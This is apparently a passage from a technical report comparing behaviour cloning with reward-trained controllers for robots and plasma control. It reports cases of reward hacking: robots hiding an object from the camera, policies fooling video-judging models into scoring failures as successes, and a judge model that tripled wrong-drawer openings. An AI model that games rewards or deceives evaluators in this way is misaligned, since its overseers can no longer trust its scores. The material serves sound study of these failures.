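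Planners and reinforcement learning run a similar search, but for actions that give good results. *RENEW* (2026) calls it model exploitation when the search finds actions whose results the model overestimates, so the high score does not carry over to the real world.

This can happen even if the model's errors are random. Suppose that 300 plans all have a true cost of 10, and that the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 7.1, compared with about 8.5 if there were only ten plans. So the more plans the planner compares, the more its lowest estimate understates the true cost. In practice the problem is often worse, because models tend to make their largest errors on unusual actions, and a wide search tries many of these.

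Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in simulated tasks, using published models that work much like V-JEPA 2's. In one task, the planner searched for a route through a door in a wall using the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidate plans in each round. The researchers carried out its best plan after every round. The success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tried, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved.

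The model's own output was almost no help in identifying bad plans. On the wall task, the predicted cost separated good plans from bad ones about as well as chance, because the planner had already lowered it for both. Restricting actions to the range in the training data helped on that task but not on one in which a robot arm moved a cube. In the cube task, the failing plans mostly combined ordinary actions in ways that the model predicted wrongly.

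Tian and colleagues' remedy is a small second network that estimates which actions would have produced the predicted states. If its estimate differs from the planned actions, the planner adds a penalty to the plan. The models predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state, so the check compares only the sum of each set. The check raised success on the wall task from 39 to 76 per cent and added at most 3.1 per cent to the planning time. The planner had been exploiting faulty position labels in the training data, and retraining the model on corrected labels gave a success rate of 82 per cent.

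Planning again after each movement also limits the damage, since new measurements expose some of the model's errors, but it does not remove the problem. On the cube task, the planner succeeded 70 per cent of the time with replanning alone and 81 per cent with both replanning and the check.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. For a looser definition, it derives a safe horizon, a planning distance within which exploitation can be avoided.

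A model can be exploitable in the formal sense and still be good enough for control. If an engineer estimates the coefficient of the one-line system as 1.0 instead of 1.2, the model predicts a cost per step of 2.14 for a gain of 0.3 and 2.54 for a gain of 1.2. The true costs are 5.74 and 2.44, so the model is exploitable because it ranks these two gains in the wrong order. Yet if the engineer chooses the gain with the lowest predicted cost overall, the result is 0.62, which has a true cost of 2.09, only 7 per cent more than the minimum.

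## Controllers trained to copy demonstrations

Planners run into their predictor's errors because they search for actions with good forecasts. Engineers can avoid that search by training a network to predict what a skilled operator would do next, then sending each prediction to the actuators. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Its training objective has the same form as a forecaster's:

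L(θ) = E[(a − π(o; θ))²], where each pair (o, a) comes from D

D is a set of recorded demonstrations, o is an observation, a is the command the demonstrator sent, and π(o; θ) is the network's prediction of that command. As with a forecaster trained on an archive, the prediction cannot affect the score by changing the world.

In use, though, the clone's predictions move motors and sensors feed the results back to it, so it acts in a closed loop even though its training never involved the results of its own outputs. The same was true of the tearing-mode network with its threshold rule, but there physicists wrote the rule that set the commands. A clone's network sets them itself, so cloning is a clearer example than any of the fusion systems of acting on the world without being trained on outcomes.

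Training also does not push a clone to outperform its demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator controls the one-line system with a gain of 0.5, at a cost of 2.45 per step. Reward training would move the gain towards 0.79 and lower the cost towards 1.95. A perfect clone stays at 0.5, because any other gain would raise its training loss.

### How robots learn from demonstrations

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works on these models and related ones. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

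RT-2, the first such model, represents movements as pieces of text, so it chooses a robot's next movement the way a language model chooses the next word. A later model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot recordings. Kadam and Parsa report that supervised training on demonstrations is still the default way to adapt a model to a particular robot, though some developers now add reward training. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* that collecting demonstrations is expensive and hard to scale.

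Most models that handle objects output an action chunk, a sequence of future movements computed from a single observation. One reason is speed. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a desktop graphics card but can send commands as often as every 20 milliseconds, so it couldn't keep up if it computed each command separately. New images don't affect the robot's movements while it carries out a chunk, so each chunk is a short open-loop stretch inside a slower closed loop.

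### Small errors that grow

A clone can match its demonstrator almost perfectly on the recordings and still fail in use. Suppose the demonstrator is the best controller for the one-line system, which has a gain of 0.79. The clone matches it exactly while the deviation is below 4 in either direction, but outputs zero beyond that. Under the demonstrator's control, the deviation stays below 4 in either direction 99.97 per cent of the time, so the clone's average squared error on the demonstrations is about 0.003, compared with an average squared command of 0.75.

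If something pushes the deviation to 5, the demonstrator brings it down to about 0.3 in three steps. The clone sends no command, so the deviation grows by a fifth at every step and reaches about 31 after ten. Even without such a push, ordinary disturbances carry the deviation past 4 about once in 3,900 steps, and it usually keeps growing from there. At the rate of the coil policy on TCV, 3,900 steps take 0.4 seconds.

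The training loss barely reflects this problem because it is an average over the states the demonstrator visits. A skilled demonstrator rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard result for choices between separate options, such as which button to press. If a controller trained to copy a demonstrator errs with probability ε per step in the states the demonstrator visits, it may make as many as T²ε errors on average in a task of T steps, because a single error can lead to unfamiliar states in which it gets every later step wrong. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the limit is an average of 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors.

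They also tested cloning in two video games. In a racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer a kart around a track it could fall off. More demonstration laps did not reduce the clone's falls, because the laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover. In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often ended up pressed against an obstacle, where it had no example to follow.

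### When even a simple expert is hard to copy

Voltages and steering angles vary continuously, so a clone practically never matches the expert's exactly. If every mismatch counts as an error, ε is practically 1 and the limit of T²ε is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures how far each command is from the expert's.

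The chosen conditions seem favourable. The system is stable both when nobody controls it and when the expert does, meaning that the effect of any push fades exponentially. The expert's commands contain no randomness and change smoothly with the state. The learner is given only demonstrations, not a description of how the system responds to commands, and it cannot experiment or query the expert.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for some systems of this kind, the error in use over H steps is still at least about 1.05^H times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130. This holds for any learning method that produces a smooth policy, if the policy responds only to the present state and the randomness in its commands, if any, is the same in every state. Methods that learn from rewards noted in the recordings do no better, because they cannot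 experiment either.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that produce identical recordings. In the simplest version, the state consists of two numbers, and the recordings show how the experts respond to the second but not to the first. A clone that copies the recorded responses must still respond to the first number somehow. If it sends a times that number, and the constants in the example are at the top of their allowed range, each step multiplies an error in the first number by

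1.5 + a in one system, and a − 0.875 in the other

These factors always differ by 2.375, so at least one of them has a size of about 1.19 or more. In the system with that factor, an error grows more than 170-fold in 30 steps. Both systems would be stable if the controller sent no commands, but then it would not match the expert.

In a simulation of a stable system built on this idea, the cloned controller's error when running the system rose during training, even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random commands did better than every learned policy because the system damped their effects.

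The result is worse for unstable systems, where errors can double at every step, and no learning method or type of policy can avoid this with only the expert's recordings. Both theorems concern the hardest cases, so they do not imply that every clone fails.

The one-line system is also unstable, but the theorem does not cover it, because the theorem requires the number of state variables to grow slowly with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough and both policies are smooth. The random disturbances in the one-line system do spread the demonstrator's states, but the clone fails because it isn't smooth. Its command jumps from −3.16 to zero at a deviation of 4.

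### Corrections, noise and chunks

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right command in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new clone on all of it, and return to step 2.

In the racing game, each round added one lap of data, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. If the demonstrator can recover quickly from any single error, the expected number of errors grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than the square of that length.

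DAgger makes training depend on the clone's outputs, because they determine which states enter the data, as in performative prediction. The correct answers still come from the demonstrator. The published algorithm ends by choosing the clone with the lowest error on the states it reaches itself. This could favour a clone that stays where the demonstrator is easy to predict, such as one that keeps its car on an empty straight road. But Ross and colleagues' guarantee also holds for a clone drawn at random from the rounds, so engineers can skip this selection.

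Asking for corrections may be unnecessary. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that adds random noise to the demonstrator's commands before they reach the actuators but records the commands without the noise. The noise pushes the system off course, and the recordings show how the demonstrator brings it back. In the one-line system, noise with a standard deviation of 2 would put the deviation beyond 4 about 10 per cent of the time instead of 0.03 per cent.

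They prove that, if the expert stabilises the system and everything is smooth, a clone trained on an equal mix of noisy and ordinary runs has an error that grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. On a simulated running robot, the method did about as well as DAgger without running the clone during data collection. The method requires someone to deliberately disturb the real system, which may be unacceptable if a bad disturbance could damage the machine.

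Action chunks help for a different reason. In a stable system, errors fade unless the clone's responses amplify them. Carrying out several commands without using new measurements gives errors time to fade before the clone responds again. Zhang and colleagues prove that moderately long chunks keep the clone's error in use within a fixed multiple of its training error, however long the task, as long as the clone's plan would be stable under the dynamics implicit in it. Predicting a chunk but using only its first command does not bring this benefit.

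Robot arms often suit this method because fast low-level controllers hold each commanded position and make the rest of the system stable. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate. On the running robot, which is unstable, chunks performed very badly. They would also work poorly on the one-line system, where disturbances grow without feedback.

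### Causal confusion

Passive records can hide both what a command does to the world and what led the demonstrator to send it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a clone that learns to drive from pictures of the windscreen and dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the clone can predict braking very well from the light. But when the clone itself drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone doesn't brake for pedestrians. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to rely on seeing pedestrians to decide when to brake, and it drives better.

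This is causal confusion, in which a clone relies on something that only accompanies the demonstrator's action. Its characteristic symptom is that a clone performs worse when given more information. The researchers cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared clones with and without a record of the car's recent path. The clone with the record predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when it drove, it covered 46 per cent less distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for the other clone, though the collision counts varied widely.

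A record of the past often reveals the demonstrator's previous action, which predicts the next one well because people rarely change course from one moment to the next. The clone therefore learns to repeat whatever it did last, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Kadam and Parsa mention the risk of irrelevant cues and the added computation as drawbacks of giving robot models long histories. Most of the models use only the present observation.

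The misleading cue can also be another object. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which a bowl is always beside the cup. The robot may learn to locate the bowl instead, and the mistake might not show until somebody moved the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) reduces such confusion by using records of where the demonstrator was looking.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work from any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that the demonstrator used. One way is to ask the demonstrator about situations in which different subsets lead to different actions. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. The other way is to run the controller with different subsets and keep whichever earns the most reward. This second way selects the controller by how its commands affect the world, which cloning does not do.

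### What aims a clone can acquire

The failures so far come from a lack of competence, since a clone that lets the deviation grow to 31 is not steering it there. A clone that competently pursued an aim of its own would be more worrying for safety.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of people would very probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone, so an imitator that did so would be easy to tell apart from a human, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate well. They also answer six opposing arguments from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others, most of which describe how a subroutine inside the imitator might cause the harm.

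The argument depends on the controller still imitating well in situations that no demonstrator faced. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is hard even for an ideal learner that weighs up every possible model of the demonstrator. In an unfamiliar situation, the learner doesn't know enough to rule out some acts that the demonstrator would never commit, so it must give them some probability. If it gives one such act a probability of 1 per cent in each of 100 unfamiliar situations, and draws its actions from these probabilities, it has a 63 per cent chance of committing the act at least once. Training the imitator further with rewards can make such acts much more likely.

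An imitator that asks for help can avoid this. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that keeps a list of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model puts the chances of turning left and right at 70 and 30 per cent, and another puts both at 50. The imitator turns left 50 per cent of the time, turns right 30 per cent of the time, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 20 per cent of the time.

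If the true model is on the list and assigns a dangerous action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action, no matter how much probability the other models assign to it. For this reason, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the paper, presents the design as a limit on what a goal-seeking subroutine could accomplish. In a small simulation of a travel agency, the imitator asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

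The proof assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator starts with, which the researchers acknowledge is often unrealistic. The guarantee is very loose for acts the demonstrator would occasionally commit. Unlike the imitator in the proof, ordinary robot models output an action whether or not the demonstrations settle what it should be.

A controller trained by imitation may copy intermediate steps that the demonstrator learned as a means to a reward. The start-up policy for EAST learned to stretch the plasma early, probably because a bonus made this worthwhile. A network trained to copy that policy's commands would also stretch the plasma early, although its own training would contain no bonus. If engineers removed the bonus, the original policy could unlearn the step through further reward training, but the copy would keep it until somebody supplied new demonstrations.

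People are a harder case because they pursue goals flexibly. A network may best predict what a person will do across many situations by representing what the person wants and working out how to get it. Such a network would also pursue those goals in new situations, for instance by finding another route when somebody blocks the usual one. *The best way to align an LLM*, a forum post about language models, takes this view. It calls a learned simulation of human behaviour "already agentic" and says its aims differ in many ways from those its developers would want.

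This objection is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, which is about extinction. People lie, compete for resources and resist attempts to stop them, and a good imitation of such people would sometimes do the same. The danger therefore depends largely on what the demonstrators did and how varied the recordings are. Someone folding laundry by remote control demonstrates how to fold laundry, but very little about how to protect oneself or gain influence.

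Before training on those recordings, most robot models have already learned from web data, including text by people with all sorts of aims. It is unclear how much this affects the robot's behaviour. Kadam and Parsa describe tests of π0.5, a successor to π0, in which web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. Those tests measured whether the robot completed its tasks, so they would not have detected a change in its aims.

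A clone of a plasma controller has much less to learn from its demonstrator, which would typically be another program. The recordings would contain magnetic measurements, target values and voltages. A network could learn from these to hold a plasma in shape, and perhaps to take a detour like the one on EAST. The recordings would contain no examples of anyone influencing an operator or preventing a shutdown for the clone to copy.

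## What reward training adds to copying

A cloned controller can do little beyond what its demonstrators showed it. Some robot developers therefore start with a clone and let it practise, using a reward to decide what it should learn from each attempt. The robot, cameras and starting policy stay the same, so these experiments show fairly directly what the reward contributes.

### Practising the hardest few seconds

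*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) starts from π0.6, which follows π0 and π0.5 in a series of models from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It covers four fiddly tasks: driving a 3-millimetre screw with an electric screwdriver, threading a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. The screw is especially hard because the screwdriver's tip is 10 centimetres from the robot's grip, which magnifies every small turn of the wrist.

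For each task, the researchers trained the model on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations and then froze it. The frozen model handled the easy parts, such as picking up the screwdriver, but was slow or failed in the 5 to 20 seconds that needed the most precision. Reward training covered only that part of the task. A person decided when that part began and judged at the end whether the attempt had worked. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

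The full model is too large to retrain on a robot within hours, so the team added a network that compresses the model's internal processing of the camera images into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". A small actor and critic, similar in role to those behind the plasma policies, use this token as input. The actor also receives the movements that the clone proposes for the next fifth of a second, and outputs an edited version. The researchers blanked out the proposal in half of the training examples because the actor might otherwise have learned to repeat it.

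Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. Success at inserting the screw rose from 20 to 65 per cent. The clone was already reliable with the charger and the Ethernet cable, so reward training mostly made the robot faster at those tasks, by about three times in the hardest phase. The robot succeeded less often when it had to do the whole screw or zip-tie task, because mistakes in the earlier steps carried over, but reward training still helped a good deal.

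Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the median Ethernet insertion took 2.9 seconds for people operating the robot by remote control, 4.6 seconds for the clone and 1.3 seconds after reward training (146, 228 and 66 steps, at 50 steps per second). Half of the reward-trained insertions were faster than every human demonstration.

The pressure to be quick comes from the discount factor, as the person judging success did not score speed. If the discount factor were 0.99 per step, as on TCV, a success would be worth 0.10 at the start of an insertion that took 228 steps, 0.23 if it took 146 and 0.52 if it took 66.

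People sometimes took over during training to correct the robot, and Xu and colleagues retrained the clone to imitate those corrections without a reward, using a version of DAgger. On the Ethernet task, one of the two easier tasks, this clone succeeded about as often as the reward-trained policy but gained much less speed, because it learned from corrections made at human speed. So on this task, corrections were enough for reliability, and the reward accounts for most of the extra speed.

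The reward-trained policy also moved differently. The clone tended to approach the port, back off, adjust and try again, sometimes several times. After reward training, the robot usually inserted the connector in one motion. If it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector slightly, using the give in the parts to work it in. Xu and colleagues report that no demonstration contained this behaviour. No one has shown that it causes harm, but the reward depended only on whether the connector went in, so it would not have penalized pressing hard enough to wear out the socket.

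### The price of leaving the demonstrations

The actor was not free to do whatever earned the most reward. Its training minimised

−Q(x, a) + β × (distance between a and ã)²

where x is the robot's state, ã is the movement the clone proposes, a is the movement the actor outputs, and Q is the critic's estimate of the future reward. The weight β sets the price of departing from the clone.

The one-line system from earlier shows what such a penalty does. Suppose that the demonstrator uses a gain of 0.5, and that training minimises the usual cost per step plus β times the average squared difference between the controller's command and the demonstrator's:

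| β | Best gain | Usual cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 2.40 |
| No limit (pure copying) | 0.50 | 2.45 |

Here an engineer can choose any point on a scale from imitation to reward training. In this example, the penalty only does harm, because the calculation already includes the exact loss from every command.

On the robot, by contrast, performance on the Ethernet task fell more when Xu and colleagues removed the penalty by setting β to 0 than when they removed any other single part of the method. Each of the actor's outputs is a list of 140 numbers, and without the penalty the actor had to search all the possible combinations with only the critic to guide it. A critic trained on a few minutes of data is bound to be wrong about most of them. The penalty keeps the search close to movements known to be reasonable.

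Reward training adds less when the policy is tied more closely to the clone. In a method called DSRL, the frozen clone generates every movement from random noise, and reward training only chooses the noise, so the policy can only do what the clone could have done. On the Ethernet task, DSRL matched the other methods' success but was considerably slower than the policy that could edit the clone's movements.

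The penalty measures how much the robot's movements differ from the clone's, regardless of the results. Pressing slightly harder therefore adds a small penalty, whether it seats a connector or cracks it.

### Copying with labels about outcomes

RECAP, another method from Physical Intelligence, retrains the whole model and uses rewards without an explicit penalty of this kind. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) tested it on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso, tasks that take a two-armed robot 5 to 15 minutes.

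The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for ending in success and a large penalty for ending in failure. The penalty has to be large. If a successful fold took 500 steps and the penalty for failure were only 300, dropping the shirt after 50 steps would score −350 and folding it would score −500, so training would favour dropping it.

A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. Comparing its predictions over time shows whether an action helped. Suppose it predicts that 300 steps remain and, 50 steps later, that 220 remain. The robot has taken 50 steps and come 80 steps closer to finishing, so its actions had an advantage of +30. If the second prediction were 280 instead, the advantage would be −30.

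A good value function helps trace failures to their causes. Physical Intelligence's post *π∗0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. The function's estimate drops when the robot grips the holder badly, well before the insertion fails.

RECAP then turns each advantage into a label, positive if it exceeds a threshold for that task and negative if not. The robot model receives the label as a few words of text next to the camera images and the instruction, and training minimises

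−log π(a; o, label), averaged over the recordings

where a is the recorded action, o is the observation, and π is the probability the model gives to that action. This is a standard imitation loss, and it applies to the bad actions as well as the good ones. Once the model is in use, it always receives the positive label.

Suppose the recordings show grip A 80 per cent of the time and grip B 20 per cent, and that a quarter of the A grips and three quarters of the B grips have positive labels. A plain clone would choose B 20 per cent of the time. A model that perfectly predicts the actions with positive labels would choose B 43 per cent of the time. If another round of practice produced positive labels at the same rate for each grip, the figure would rise to 69 per cent.

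RECAP therefore blurs the line between the two kinds of controller. Its loss has the same form as a clone's, but repeated rounds move the policy towards whatever earns reward because the labels contain information about outcomes. In the first stage, the recordings come from people operating robots, so the model learns from the results of their actions, as the tearing-mode network learned from past shots. In later rounds, the recordings also come from the robot's own attempts, so the results of the model's commands shape its parameters. The formula for the loss is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the model is learning from its own actions.

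Human corrections are an exception, since they always receive a positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues admit that this is imperfect, because people don't always act well and taking over can disrupt a task.

The final policies completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on espresso and on the most varied laundry as a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and failed about half as often. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every task except the most varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

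Some of the tests used no corrections, though people still judged the results and reset the scene. After two rounds of 300 unaided attempts at folding T-shirts, the robot completed 50 per cent more folds per hour. In another test, the shirt started in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly, and the robot had to finish with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

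Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same data with two established methods. One was a form of policy gradient, which directly adjusts the policy towards actions with higher advantages. The other was a weighted form of imitation that largely ignores poor actions. Both policies completed far fewer T-shirts per hour.

RECAP's main limitation is that it rarely produces actions missing from its recordings. In the example of the two grips, the probability of a third grip that was never recorded would stay near zero, however good that grip was. New actions have to come from randomness in the policy or from people who step in, and Amin and colleagues call their approach to exploration relatively naive.

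### Designs between the poles

In *RL²-VLA*, Tan, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train a small policy on the clone's demonstration data, with no further practice on the robot, and mixed its output with the frozen clone's.

Mixing reduced the error at the 1,024 recorded moments when the clone's action was furthest from the demonstrator's, and increased it at the 1,024 when it was closest. Mixing in almost any second policy would produce some of this pattern, because the moments were chosen by the size of the clone's error, and a large error leaves much more room for improvement than a tiny one.

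A test on a real robot arm is better evidence. The arm had to put a roll of tape into a toolbox. With constant mixing, it approached the tape inaccurately. When a failure detector switched the mixing on only as failure became likely, the clone alone brought the arm to the tape, and the combination then lifted the tape high enough to clear the side of the box.

| Design | What the demonstrations do | What the reward does |
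|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Supply every target | Nothing |
| DAgger | Supply every target, including corrections | Nothing |
| RECAP | Supply the first recordings and later corrections | Labels recorded actions as good or bad |
| DSRL | Train a frozen clone that makes every movement | Trains a network that picks the clone's random input |
| Tan and colleagues | Train a frozen clone that acts alone until failure looks likely | Trains a second policy to mix in |
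| RL Token | Train a frozen clone that proposes every movement | Trains an actor that edits the proposal, at a price β |
| Coil policy on TCV | Nothing | Supplies the whole objective |

### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

The reward has to measure what the engineers want, and in physical tasks it often comes from a camera. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early failure. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one, and a network learned a reward from their choices. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The policy could learn this behavior without any notion of an observer, because positions that looked right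 from that angle earned more reward and training reinforced them.

Real hardware adds more ways to get a high score. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors. A program proposed connections, tested each circuit physically and bred new ones from those that scored best. Early circuits never oscillated by chance, so the score also gave credit for any strong output, even noise. Half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator, though one oscillator stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on the next bench. Some other circuits scored well by acting as radios, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

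*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories, describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to tell two tones apart. The circuit reportedly worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on one chip's manufacturing quirks.

Nobody would have expected the office computers to affect the oscillator's score. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly produce such a result, because it contains only the physical connections that somebody thought to program. Policies trained in a simulator, including most plasma control policies, can exploit the simulator's errors but can't discover connections it leaves out, such as one to a soldering iron. RL Token and RECAP train on real robots, where policies can use physical connections that nobody planned.

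*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 more recent surprises from across machine learning. It lists fusion control among the applications where a gap between the reward and the designers' intention would be alarming. The gaps seen in fusion control so far have been mild, such as policies that neglected the plasma's shape when the reward did not include it.

Recent robot experiments have again produced policies that look successful on camera but fail. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers want a model to score the robot from video instead. Xu and colleagues suggest automating their own success labels this way. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies from scratch with various models as the only source of reward. Across 40 tasks, most of them simulated, policies trained on GPT-5's scores succeeded at least half the time on 7 tasks,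 and those trained on Gemini 3 Pro's scores did so on 5. The model giving the reward scored many of the failures as successes. The policies had learned to place the gripper where it hid the object, which the model scored as lifting, or to hover beside the object, which the model scored as grasping.

Schroeder and colleagues' reward model, which they trained partly on videos of failed attempts, reached the same standard on 24 tasks. In a review of failed attempts, mistaking failure for success was the main error in 9 per cent of cases for their model and 42 per cent for GPT-5. When they trained their model only on near-expert videos, policies exploited it much more often.

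### Better and worse at the same time

The failures in those tests were easy to detect, because the robots did not do their tasks. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a case in which reward training made a robot better at its task and worse in another respect. They began with an imitation-trained policy that was supposed to open the middle drawer of three but sometimes opened the upper one. They then trained it in simulation on scores from Robometer, a model that judges videos of robots, and ran the results on a real arm, with 120 trials for each version:

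| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Then Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Then the simulator's true measure of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Testing Robometer beforehand would also have reassured them, because in simulation it scored a success above a failure 85 per cent of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was 54 per cent, which is close to chance. The overall figure was higher because most of the other failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, which are easy to recognise.

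Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that combines a reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The new probability of each kind of attempt is proportional to

old probability × e^(score / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty, as before. In simulation, the starting policy opened the right drawer 17 per cent of the time and only the wrong one 14 per cent. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for the right drawer, 0.61 for the wrong one and about 0.18 for everything else. If every attempt received the average score for its kind, a β of 0.5 would raise the right drawer to 30 per cent and the wrong one to 23. The measured results were 27 and 25.

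Raising β does not solve the problem. With a β of 2, the formula gives 20 and 16 per cent, so both still rise, but more slowly. Luo and colleagues saw the same in training, where wrong drawers became more common as the policy moved further from its starting point. A penalty that ties a policy to its demonstrations limits the damage a bad reward can do, but it also limits the benefit, because it discourages helpful and harmful changes alike.

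The formula does let engineers test for this before training. They can run the untrained policy a few hundred times, score the attempts and check whether any unwanted kind of attempt scores above those it would replace. This test correctly predicted the direction in all nine cases that Luo and colleagues tried, and seven of the predictions were made before training. Another model they tested, introduced in *RoboReward* (2026), had the same flaw on the drawer task. Its developers had already warned that even small errors in a reward can noticeably affect what a policy learns.

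The researchers could fix this because the training took place in simulation. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the video again and scored the new version. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. On the real arm, the rate of opening the wrong drawer fell to 10.8 per cent, while the success rate stayed at 18.3 per cent. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

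It is unclear how common such problems are. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of models that judge robots, finds that researchers have hardly studied how far a robot policy can be trained against such a judge before the judge's scores stop reflecting performance on the task. It proposes scoring each saved version of the policy with several other judges not used in training. A policy that had only learned to score well with the training judge should score badly with the others, unless they share that judge's weakness.

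### How the two kinds of controller compare

A clone is easier to predict than a reward-trained controller in familiar situations, because the demonstrations show roughly what it will do, but it may do almost anything in unfamiliar ones. Predicting a reward-trained controller requires knowing the reward and every way the controller could earn it, and people can miss some of those ways, as they did with the radio. Luo and colleagues' test makes this prediction easier, but only for kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

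Reward training can produce a controller that beats its demonstrators by a wide margin, as the Ethernet results show, whereas imitation only trains a controller to match them. But reward training often depends on the demonstrations to get that far. Xu and colleagues tried two other reward-based methods on the same task, both of which chose one command at a time. Neither learned the task, because a single reward after hundreds of steps gave them too little guidance.

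Recovery from disturbances depends only partly on the reward. Reward training and DAgger both include the controller's own mistakes, which plain cloning does not, and they were about equally reliable on the Ethernet task. On T-shirts, RECAP did better with the robot's own attempts than with demonstrations and corrections alone, so rewards can help. Neither copying nor reward training prepares a controller for disturbances that never occurred during training. For example, the frozen policy on EXL-50U lost accuracy while the plasma current fell.

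Clones and reward-trained policies differ most in their exposure to a badly chosen reward. A clone has no score to raise by blocking a camera or opening the wrong drawer, so it will do these things only by accident or because a demonstrator did. Luo and colleagues' clone opened the wrong drawer in 8 per cent of its trials on the real arm, and nothing in imitation training would have raised that figure. Training with Robometer's reward tripled it. For this to happen, opening the wrong drawer only had to score better than most of what the robot was already doing. The reward-trained policy did not have to plan or be cleverer than the clone. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) shows how little it can take to find such a loophole. In one simulated task, a robot could inflate its reward by holding its arm in a particular region, as if pressing a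 button. Random movements almost never revealed this, but once a target happened to lie inside the region, a standard learning method found it consistently.

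## Which physical systems count as agents

A robot can learn to hide an object from the camera without planning to deceive anyone, so it is not obvious whether the robot is an agent. So far this report has used "agent" to mean a system that pursues goals, so classifying a particular system requires a test for whether it pursues any. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, which give different results for the plasma policies.

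### Predicting a system from its goals

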